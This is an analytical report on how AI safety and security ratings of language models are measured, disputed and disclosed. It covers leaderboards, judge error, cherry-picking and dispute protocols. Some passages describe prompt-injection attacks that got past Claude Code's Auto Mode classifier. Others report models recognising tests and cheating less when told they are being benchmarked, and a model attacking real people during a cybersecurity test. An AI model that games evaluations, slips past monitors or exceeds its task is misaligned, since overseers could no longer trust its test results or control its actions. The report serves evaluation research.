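Ratings have long had few models in common. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) observed that nothing ensured that developers' major models went through the same safety tests. It cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 to evaluate their leading models by March 2024. To address this, it ran 24 models through the same five benchmarks. Several leaderboards now do something similar, but they choose different models, and new versions arrive so quickly that two raters working a few months apart may test different products.

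F5's public table lists only the top ten models, which makes this worse. The hospital would most want a second opinion on a model that another rater had scored badly, and such a model is the least likely to appear in the table. The listed models also have nearly the same score, which makes them poorly suited to measuring the correlation between F5's scores and another rater's.

### Why sustainability ratings disagree

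Investors have had a similar problem with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the ratings six agencies gave the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. At 0.54, one agency's ratings account for only about 29% of the variation in another's.

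They divided the disagreement into three parts. Scope is what a rating covers, for example whether it considers a company's political lobbying. Measurement is how raters assess the same topic. One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover, and another by the number of court cases workers bring. Weights are how much each topic counts towards the total.

To separate the parts, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and calculated each company's score in each category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's published ratings. This let them compare two agencies on the categories both covered, using a common set of weights, and measure how much of the gap between the ratings remained.

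Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%. So if the agencies had all used the same weights, they would still have disagreed nearly as much. An agency that scored a company well in one category also tended to score it well in others, which suggests that a rater's general opinion of a company influences its supposedly separate measurements.

There is no reason to expect the same percentages for AI models, because ESG agencies rely heavily on what companies disclose, while a model rater can run an experiment and repeat it. But measurement may well be the largest source of disagreement for AI models too, since Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the scoring method generally mattered more than the prompts.

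Two tests with the same name can measure models differently. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* describes two ways of running a well-known set of 400 harmful requests. The original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to each request and judges the responses with its own classifier. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends the requests directly and uses a different judge. A developer could truthfully quote either result as its HarmBench score.

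### F5 and FAR.AI, part by part

F5's and FAR.AI's ratings differ greatly in scope, the first point in the scheme. F5's CASI covers harmful output in general, while FAR.AI covers only weapons and hacking. A model could therefore have excellent safeguards against weapon-making and still write abusive messages on request, or the reverse.

The measurements also differ, even where the harms overlap. F5 looks for the easiest attack that works and considers how sophisticated it had to be. FAR.AI looks for an attack that works on nearly every request in a domain and calculates what it cost to find. A simple trick that extracts one dangerous answer but fails on most other requests could lower a model's CASI without affecting FAR.AI's count.

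FAR.AI has no explicit weights, but its counting rule has a similar effect. A jailbreak that is universal in any one of the five domains counts once, so strong safeguards in biology can't make up for weak ones in chemistry, as they could in an average. This rule makes sense if the worry is that a terrorist will use whichever domain has weak safeguards. It is harsher than an average on uneven models like Grok 4.5.

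Nobody can calculate the percentages for this pair, because F5 and FAR.AI rated none of the same models and F5's public table gives one CASI per model, with no scores by type of harm. But F5's table shows how much scope alone can matter. Along with CASI, F5 publishes each model's average performance on standard tasks and a combined figure it calls the risk-to-performance ratio. For all ten models, the combined figure matches a weighted average of 60% CASI and 40% performance.

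In the ranking by combined figure, Claude Sonnet 5 falls from first to ninth, and Claude Opus 5.5 rises from eighth to first. The rank correlation between the two orders is about −0.45, although both use the same operator's security tests. CASI makes up 60% of the combined figure, but the ten CASI scores are within nine points of each other, while the performance scores are spread over 39 points. Performance therefore affects the order more than CASI does, although it has only 40% of the weight.

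### Which disagreements help a buyer

Differences in scope and weights are mostly useful. If the hospital's model will summarise referral letters, a prompt-injection test is more relevant than a test for weapons instructions. Two ratings that cover these separately are therefore more useful to the hospital than two that combine them in the same proportions, and averaging the separate ratings would hide the weaker score.

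Measurement is harder, because it includes both the attacks and the judging. The disagreement is useful if FAR.AI found a real attack that F5 didn't try. If both raters got the same answers from the model but one judge marked them wrongly, the disagreement is an error, and the buyer learns nothing about the model from it. Agreement doesn't rule out a judging error, since both raters may use the same judge.

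Two raters could separate these cases by exchanging saved answers. For example, F5's judge could mark the answers that FAR.AI collected, using FAR.AI's definition of success. If its verdicts match FAR.AI's, any difference in the raters' results for the same model must come from the attacks, the settings or the formula. If they don't match, people can read the disputed answers and decide which judge was wrong. FAR.AI already offers its unredacted report to established security researchers on request, so F5 could start by requesting it.

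## What does a good score prove about a model in use?

Even if F5 and FAR.AI exchanged their saved answers and agreed that a model deserved its high score, the hospital would know only how the model behaved in two test setups. The hospital will be running a product built on that model, with its own settings and tools, and will face attackers who have also read the ratings.

### From the tested model to the product

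A model's security can depend heavily on how a company runs it, so a rater could truthfully publish different scores under the same model name. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in one test, prompt-injection attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent could act freely and 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions.

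Filters usually make a product safer than the bare model, while connected tools usually make it less safe. If the hospital's model only drafts replies, a nurse can catch a bad one. If it can also look up records and send email, instructions hidden in a referral letter might get it to send a patient's file to a stranger. A jailbreak test that only exchanges messages with the model, without its tools, doesn't cover this kind of attack.

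Users change the settings as well. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each command or file change. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in a mode that skips these requests, so results from a test with the requests switched on would not have applied to those sessions.

Products also change after the test, sometimes in parts that the buyer never sees. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) explains that when Claude Code runs the model Opus 5 in its automatic mode, a different model, Sonnet 5, checks the actions. An update to Sonnet 5 could therefore make the product less or more secure while a leaderboard still listed "Opus 5". The Codex figures came from versions available on 17 July 2026, and by the time Anthropic published them on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer.

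### Claude Code's Auto Mode

Anthropic introduced that automatic mode, called Auto Mode, in March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) presents it as a compromise, because people who must approve every action soon stop reading the requests, and a sandbox (an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage) takes work to configure. In Auto Mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. On 14 August, Auto Mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans.

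Before the switch, Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code with 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode. Anthropic reported this as an attack success rate of 0.00%. Anthropic's Cat Wu had already told an audience that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", as the programmer Willison (2026) reports on his blog.

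On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who publishes as wunderwuzzi (2026), described an attack in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. He asked Claude Code, running Opus 5 in Auto Mode, to summarise a web page he controlled, and it ended up running his code on the computer. He tried three variants five times each. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that they succeeded three, three and four times, or 10 out of 15. Two weeks earlier, veganmosfet had succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with a separate attack, using a newer version of Claude Code and a higher effort setting than Trajectory Labs had used.

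Rehberger reported his attack to Anthropic, which told him that Auto Mode was working as designed. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes his paraphrase of the rest of the reply, which described Auto Mode as a convenience that relies on a "best-effort classifier" and doesn't guarantee security. Crosley says Anthropic closed the report as "Informative". The reply fits the August announcement, which warned that Auto Mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves, but it is harder to reconcile with Wu's remark.

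Anthropic mainly claimed that Auto Mode is safer than the approval requests it replaced, and Rehberger's result doesn't contradict that. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic had a research vendor replace one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while Auto Mode blocked 89%.

The classifier still missed 11% of the commands. In another test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of an earlier version, cites a 17% miss rate that Anthropic had reported for production traffic. The evaluation itself found a significantly higher rate, partly because the classifier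 didn't monitor file edits. A higher rate is unsurprising, since the evaluation used deliberately ambiguous tasks.

| Test of Auto Mode | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | Classifier missed an action it should have blocked | 17% |
| Commands from the study of paid testers | Classifier missed a dangerous command | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after the fixes | Classifier missed an attack | 7% |
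| Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios | Attack achieved its harmful aim | 0% |
| veganmosfet's attack | Attack succeeded | 60% (6 of 10) |
| Rehberger's attack | Attacker's code ran | 67% (10 of 15) |

A classifier that misses 7% of attacks can still be part of a product with a 0% attack success rate, because an attack has to get past the model before the classifier matters. With Auto Mode off and no other safeguards, Trajectory Labs' attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If this average covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts. A fall from two to zero could easily be chance, so the test provides almost no evidence about how much Auto Mode's checks helped.

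### What zero successes can support

A result of 0.00% doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which FAR.AI used for its cost estimates. For 720 attempts, it gives an upper limit of about 0.4%.

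But Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and the ten runs of a scenario may nearly always have the same outcome. If they always do, the repeats add no information, *n* is 72, and the upper limit rises to about 4%. If the outcomes of repeated runs have a correlation of 0.5, ten runs give as much information as about 1.8 independent ones, by the same formula as for RiskRubric's scanners. The test is then equivalent to about 131 independent attempts, with an upper limit of about 2.3%.

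We can't tell from the zeros which limit is closest, because a correlation can't be estimated from results that never vary. Results for other models could help. GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.83% with the reviewer on corresponds to 42 successes, which could have come from 42 different scenarios or from as few as five. Anthropic's announcement doesn't break them down by scenario. Trajectory Labs could resolve this by publishing how many of the ten runs succeeded in each scenario.

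Suppose the hospital's model had the same clean result and received ten letters a year that each hid a different attack of the kind in the test. The chance that at least one attack succeeds during the year is about 4% at the 0.4% limit and about 34% at the 4% limit. These are worst cases, and the true risk could be much smaller. But both figures hold only if real attacks are like the ones in the test, and repeating the test can't establish that.

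### Why both results can be correct

Luck doesn't explain the gap between 0% and 67%. If Rehberger's attack worked only 0.4% of the time, the chance of three successes in five runs would be less than one in a million. His sample is small, so the attack's true success rate could be from about 38% to 88% (treating the 15 runs as independent tries of one attack), but even 38% is far above both limits for Trajectory Labs' scenarios.

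Trajectory Labs' 0.00% is an estimated average over 72 attacks, while Rehberger's 67% is how often one attack worked after he designed it for this target. He called his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", which seems right, because the 67% doesn't estimate how often Auto Mode fails in general. The 0.00% also doesn't estimate how often Auto Mode fails against him.

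A product can score 0.00% on a test and still fail most of the time against an attacker who finds the right attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 attacks on a product are possible. Five work 80% of the time and the rest never work, so the average success rate is 0.4%. A tester who picks 72 of the attacks at random has about a 69% chance of missing all five, and will then report a success rate of 0.00% however many times they repeat those 72.

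Trajectory Labs' scenarios weren't a random sample either. It had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that it didn't report on. This had the advantage that every model in the comparison faced attacks nobody had tuned to it. Boris Cherny, another Anthropic employee, had posted that layered defences could reduce prompt injection on unseen attacks to about zero, and in this test they did. But an unseen attack can still be badly suited to its target, and an adaptive attacker keeps revising it to suit the target better. Anthropic may also have trained its newer models to resist the kinds of attack that worked on Opus 4.7, which would help them more in this test than against new kinds of attack.

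The test is better evidence about which models resist these particular attacks. With the reviewer off, the attacks succeeded 137 times against GPT-5.6 Sol, so they worked in at least 14 of the 72 scenarios. They apparently succeeded only twice in total against Anthropic's three models without safeguards. That gap is too wide to be chance, even if repeated attempts at the same scenario add no evidence. A buyer should remember that Anthropic paid for the comparison, but Rehberger's result gives no reason to doubt it, because he didn't report testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

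### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

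AISI researchers had already found that models from more than one developer could tell tests from real use, though some raised the question of whether they were being tested unprompted more often than others (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

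A model can consider the possibility of a test and still do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in those episodes. The figure also comes from an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model acts when it has a chance to depart from its intended goals. In a refusal test, by contrast, the request is openly harmful. A rater who asks for nerve-agent instructions may send the same message as a terrorist, and a model that can't tell them apart can't refuse only the rater. A model that suspects a test every time, including in ordinary use, might behave the same way in tests and ordinary use. The 96% would therefore be much more informative alongside the same rate measured in ordinary use.

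Prompt-injection tests are probably more prone to this problem. If the files and names in a test look made up, the model may treat them as signs of a hidden attack and respond more cautiously than it would in real use, which would inflate its score.

Experiments on whether test awareness changes behaviour have had mixed results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving well because they were being tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

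A small experiment on a newer model found a larger effect from a general hint. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It measured cheating in one artificial environment, so it can't show how refusals would change, but it does suggest that a result from one model version may not hold for the next.

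Developers could measure the effect of test awareness directly. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. A security rater could run the same attacks with and without a line stating what the test measures, and publish both rates. It could also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested by hiding attacks in records of real work, as Apollo did for Auto Mode.

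A model that thinks it is being tested can also look worse than it is, because it may go along with a harmful request if it believes nobody will be hurt. That alone doesn't justify dismissing a bad result, because the model can be wrong about being in a simulation. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

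A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one. If the hospital's model sends a patient's file to an attacker in a test, and the judge read the result correctly, the model has a weakness. The hospital's own filters might stop that attack, but the hospital now knows what to check. If the model resists all 72 attacks, the hospital knows only that those attacks failed against that version with those settings. Another attack might still work.

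## What should an operator disclose, and how can a developer contest a score?

The hospital can know which attacks failed, and against which version, only if the operator publishes those details, and the operator has good reasons to withhold some of them. Once the test is public, developers can train their models on the prompts, and attackers get a list of attacks ranked by how well they work. But outsiders can't check whether the prompts were harmful or whether the judge marked the answers correctly unless they can see the test.

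This conflict affects only the contents of the test. An operator can disclose most of what a reader needs to interpret a score without revealing anything about the prompts.

### What to publish and what to show in confidence

An operator could publish everything in this table without helping anyone cheat.

| Detail | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and test date | Check whether the result covers the model now on sale |
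| System prompt, filters, tools and reasoning level | Compare the tested setup with their own |
| The judge, and its error rates on human-labelled answers | Correct the reported attack success rate |
| Number of prompts, and tries per prompt | Avoid comparing a one-try rate with a 100-try rate |
| Margins of error | Tell a real lead from a tie |
| Weights and grade boundaries | Recalculate the grade for their own priorities |
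| Who paid, and what the operator sells to whom | Judge which way a bias would run |
| Dated log of changes to the method | Tell a weaker model from a harder test |

The test items, the model's raw answers and the judge's decision on each answer are more sensitive. A raw answer may contain working instructions for a weapon, and a list of decisions shows which attacks succeed. An operator can still show these records to a checker who promises to keep them secret. RiskRubric already requires its scanners to keep such records for audit.

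An operator can also give the public some of this benefit by retiring part of its test each year and publishing the old prompts, with the answers and verdicts, after removing anything dangerous. It can also publish a hash of the current test before testing starts. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the code. A checker who later sees the test can recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody swapped the prompts after seeing the scores, although this doesn't show that the prompts were any good.

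### What FAR.AI and Gray Swan publish

FAR.AI discloses most of the items in the table. *AI Security Leaderboard* gives the weeks of testing, the reasoning level for each model, the thresholds for success, 95% intervals and the full cost calculation. It also names the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, and compares the judge's verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. The verdicts matched the labels on 89.0% of the answers. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

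FAR.AI also published how it chose those 600 answers, so readers can find a weakness in the check. The answers came from Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Of the four models in the headline results, only Gemini was in the sample. FAR.AI argues that the judge's errors don't affect the comparison between models, because the judge's error rates were similar across them. The evidence for this is good for Grok and Gemini, where the judge missed 23.0% and 24.7% of jailbreaks. But Claude and GPT rarely gave a harmful answer, so 100 answers from each are too few to estimate well how many the judge misses. The gap between the two pairs of models is probably too wide for this to matter, but it could matter if the scores were closer.

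FAR.AI's staff also rechecked every answer where the judge and the human disagreed. This is sensible, but it tends to make the judge look more accurate than it is, because nobody rechecks an answer that both got wrong.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private but lets anyone reuse its charts and the data behind them. It dates the measurements, keeps a changelog, and publishes an independence policy and a page for reporting errors. With the chart data, the hospital could recalculate a ranking or follow a model over time, but it couldn't check whether a particular answer was really a failure.

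### Picking the best of many private tests

An operator can publish everything in the table and still mislead readers if it lets developers choose which results appear. The best evidence of this comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by how much people like their answers, not by security. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the contests between them.

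*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that some developers tested many versions of a model under anonymous labels, then published a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and academic labs had none.

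Picking the best of several results raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. Every measured score is partly luck, and the developer keeps the luckiest one. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the best of *N* equally good versions will on average beat its true score by:

- 1.54σ for 10 versions
- about 2.0σ for 27 versions
- 2.25σ for 50 versions

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering the same model twice without telling the operator. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

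The operator, LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the scores don't show a real difference. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can choose between two scores benefits even when they differ only by chance.

The two sides also disagree about how large the benefit is. The summary of Singh and colleagues' paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena replied that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

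The formula helps reconcile these numbers. The margin of about 21 points on the identical copies implies a σ of about 11, so the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 21 points. LMArena's 11 points imply a σ of about 5, which is plausible with more votes. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require versions that really differ in how much voters like them.

LMArena also argued that the effect disappears as new votes arrive. The part due to luck does shrink. If a lucky 11 points came from 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would cut the advantage to about 5.5. But if a developer chose the version that best suits Arena's voters, that version will keep its score, even if it is no better at anything else. LMArena considers this a benefit, because the leaderboard helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if Arena's voters want what other users want. Meta's Llama 4 entry shows how the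 two groups' preferences can differ. Meta had entered a version customised for human preference, and Arena's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer.

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so its results are weak evidence about the live leaderboard. Models' results on the two are closely correlated, so some benefit probably carries over, but Singh and colleagues didn't measure how much.

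The researchers had an interest in the outcome too. Several worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

Security ratings are exposed to the same problem. Suppose the hospital's Model 1 has a true attack success rate of 12%, and its developer can privately test ten equally good versions, each on 200 fresh prompts. The standard deviation is about 2.3 points, so the best version will show a rate of about 8.5%. With the same weights as before, its overall score rises from 89.2 to 91.3, and it gets an A without being any more secure. (If all ten versions faced the same 200 prompts, the gain would be smaller, because only the model's own randomness would vary.)

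### What Arena changed

The operator, now called Arena, has since changed several of its practices. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models quietly removed from the contests, while the official list had 47. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, retired models go on a public list, starting in June 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has recorded changes to the method since July 2025, including a new weighting to correct for some models appearing more often than others. On 18 September 2025, Arena added a "preliminary" tag for any model it had tested anonymously before release, which stays until the model receives enough new votes.

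Arena did not adopt the researchers' first recommendation, to publish every result, including those of private versions. The researchers also asked for a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the current policy, still lets developers test several versions before release, "subject to our system's constraints". Developers can withdraw a version during the test, and Arena shares the results only with them. Willison complained in 2025 that Arena's first reply did not address this point, and the complaint still holds.

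Arena now has more to lose by upsetting developers. By June 2026, it was selling evaluations to AI labs and other companies at a rate of $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

The simplest remedy is to add a line to the disclosure table for the number of versions each developer tested and the number of results the operator held back. Readers could then discount a score if they knew it was the best of ten. The line would also help in other cases. In the summary of its November 2026 contest, for example, Gray Swan counts 26 tested models but ranks 24. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as two models not yet being on sale, but a sentence giving the reason would save readers from guessing.

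### A rating with everything in the open

At the other extreme, an operator can publish the whole test. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, which grades models on four risks named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The team ran 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks on 18 models and released the code, data and results.

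Because the items were already public, models may have seen them in training. The researchers therefore use the original wording only for comparison and score each model on four variations of each request, such as a paraphrase or a follow-up that asks the model to reconsider. They also build the request into an invented work setting with its own documents and instructions.

Readers can choose how the dashboard combines these results. One view averages them, and another counts only the worst result for each item. On average, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B are practically tied, at 72.42 and 72.35. In the worst-case view, Llama falls to 35.83 and Gemma to 50.28. A hospital worried about an attacker who rephrases a request until it works should use the second view, and an operator that published only the average would have hidden the difference. (Taking the worst of several results also collects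 more of the judge's mistakes, so some of the fall may not be real.)

A slider controls how much a model's general ability counts against it. With a safety score *s*, a capability score *c* and a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the final score is:

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Suppose two models both have a safety score of 80, but one has a capability of 20 and the other 60. At a weight of 0.5, the first model's score stays at 80 and the second's drops to about 57. The reasoning is that a more capable model can do more damage when its safeguards fail. The hospital may well want the more capable model, and can set the weight to zero.

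The open code also lets outsiders check the judging for bias. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI judge the answers that have no fixed solution, and those two developers have the best overall grades. The judges agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but the human check covered only about 95 answers. Anyone who suspects that the judges favour their own developers' models can rerun the test with a different judge, whereas with a secret test they would have to trust the operator.

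But publishing the test makes selective testing easier. Meta had to submit its private versions to Arena, which could count them, whereas a developer can run the Systemic Risk Index on its own computers hundreds of times, keep the version with the best score, and never tell anyone. It can also use the published code to generate new variations and train on those. Rewording the prompts protects against a model that has memorised the originals, but much less against a developer trying to do well on this particular test.

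Rewriting the test items also introduces errors. A human rater who compared 96 rewritten items with the originals found that 83% still tested the same harm. Among manipulation items, only 67% did, so a third of those may test something else.

Publishing the evidence also doesn't guarantee people will understand it. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard. Twenty felt they understood what the score meant, but only ten felt they understood what it did not represent. This was a small group of volunteers describing their own understanding, so the real gap could be larger.

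A mixed design would avoid some of these problems. An operator could publish the code, the judge and a set of practice items, and keep a second set private for the official score. Developers could then check whether the method is sound. If a model did much better on the practice items than on the private ones, readers would have reason to suspect that its developer had trained on the practice items.

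### Rules that security companies already use

A developer that thinks its score is wrong needs a way to contest it, and the security industry has argued for years about how this should work. Some companies, such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard, rate other companies' cyber defences by scanning their systems from outside. The rated companies complained about mistakes, for instance when a scan attributed someone else's server to them. In 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce published the *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings*, with support from raters and large companies they rated.

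There are six principles. Raters should:

- explain how they reach a rating;
- let rated companies challenge it and submit corrections, and mark it as disputed until they resolve the matter;
- base ratings on evidence and validate their methods;
- give notice before changing a method, and explain how the change will affect existing ratings;
- keep commercial relationships from influencing ratings;
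- protect confidential information that a company submits during a dispute.

Most of these principles would apply to AI models with little change. The principle about notice would have covered the hypothetical model that lost almost six points when RiskRubric changed its weights. However, the principles are voluntary and don't name anyone to punish a rater that ignores them.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include antivirus vendors and the labs that test them, has a more detailed procedure. Under its testing protocol, a lab announces a public test in advance and publishes its plan. Vendors can comment on the plan and later on their results. The lab must also disclose how it funded the test and any material conflicts of interest.

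The protocol grew out of long-running disputes between vendors and testers. The best known involved NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas. In February 2017 the security vendor CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop NSS Labs from publishing a test of its software, arguing that the test was incomplete and that NSS Labs had obtained the software improperly. The judge refused, and NSS Labs published a poor result for CrowdStrike. In 2018 NSS Labs brought an antitrust suit against CrowdStrike, two other vendors and AMTSO, alleging that they had conspired to shut out labs that didn't follow AMTSO's protocol.

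CrowdStrike and NSS Labs settled in May 2019 on confidential terms. NSS Labs withdrew the 2017 result, acknowledging that the result was inaccurate and that it had tested CrowdStrike's product without properly turning on the protective features. NSS Labs dropped the rest of the antitrust case later that year and closed in 2020. Neither dispute reached a trial, so no court decided whether the protocol restricted competition.

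The case supports both sides of the argument over a right of reply. If NSS Labs' later statement is accurate, buyers had a misleading result for more than two years, and checking the settings before the test could have prevented this. But NSS Labs made the statement as part of a settlement with a much richer opponent, so it is weaker evidence than an independent finding. NSS Labs' antitrust complaint also raised a fair worry that vendors who help write the rules for testers could use them to exclude testers they dislike.

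### The protocol reaches AI products

*AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), from the Austin testing company SecureIQLab, applies AMTSO's protocol to AI. It describes a plan to test AI firewalls, which sit between users and a model and block dangerous prompts and answers. The plan lists 18 products under consideration, including one from F5.

SecureIQLab's test schedule gives vendors a right of reply. The test started on 1 April 2026, and vendors could comment on how SecureIQLab had configured their products before the main testing began on 18 May. Disputes opened on 22 June, and publication was planned for 20 July. Vendors have two weeks after receiving their results to submit a dispute with evidence. SecureIQLab retests only if it confirms a configuration error, and it applies any scoring change to every vendor. It has the final say and doesn't change results after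 publication.

The plan also makes selective publication harder. A vendor can withdraw only if its product is out of scope or not yet generally available, or if SecureIQLab decides that publishing would not serve the public interest. If a vendor withdraws after testing, the report lists it as "Tested, not published". Readers then know that a result exists, which they can't know under Arena's policy on private versions. But the public-interest exception is vague, and vendors can invoke it until the dispute phase ends, by which time they may have seen a bad result.

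SecureIQLab funds the test itself, but vendors can buy the right to use their results in marketing. A vendor with a bad result has no reason to buy, so SecureIQLab earns more if more products do well. A filter vendor that runs a leaderboard has the opposite incentive. The protocol allows SecureIQLab's arrangement as long as the lab discloses it.

A buyer should therefore not take compliance with AMTSO's protocol as proof that a test measures security well. SecureIQLab's own representative signed the compliance statement, "to the best of my knowledge and belief". AMTSO can review whether a lab gave notice, treated vendors equally and disclosed its funding, but these checks don't show that the 32 scenarios resemble real attacks or that the scoring makes sense. In SecureIQLab's scheme, a product that records an attack but lets it through earns 25% for that test. A firewall that logged every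 theft of the hospital's patient records and stopped none would earn 25% on those tests without protecting the records.

### When a correct correction makes a score worse

A right of reply is most useful when the developer knows something the operator doesn't, such as that the operator tested an outdated version or that a filter wasn't working that day. NSS Labs' mistake was of this kind. The developer has no such advantage in judging whether an answer was harmful, and it has an obvious interest in a verdict of harmless.

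Even if the operator accepts only valid objections, the process can bias the score. Suppose the judge marked 24 of Model 1's 200 answers as harmful, but four of those were harmless, and the judge missed four others that were harmful. The errors cancel, so the reported rate of 12% is correct. The developer successfully contests the four harmless answers but has no reason to mention the four harmful ones that the judge missed. The reported rate falls to 10%, which raises the overall score to 90.4 and gives Model 1 an A, even though the true rate is still 12%.

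Developers with enough staff to contest every answer will gradually get better scores than those without, unless the operator looks for errors in both directions. When a developer wins a dispute about the judge, human reviewers should also recheck the answers that the judge marked as harmless, for that model and its competitors. With 200 prompts, they could read all of these answers. For a larger test, they could read a random sample and correct the rate with the formula for judge errors.

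A two-week dispute period, though short for an antivirus product, is long for an AI model that its developer may replace the following month. If the developer can postpone publication by raising another objection, the rating may appear after everyone has stopped using the model. The operator should set the publication date in advance and release the score on that date, marked as disputed if necessary, as the 2017 principles recommend. If the developer fixes the weakness in the meantime, the operator can test the new version and list it separately. The old score should stay, because it was correct for the version customers were using.

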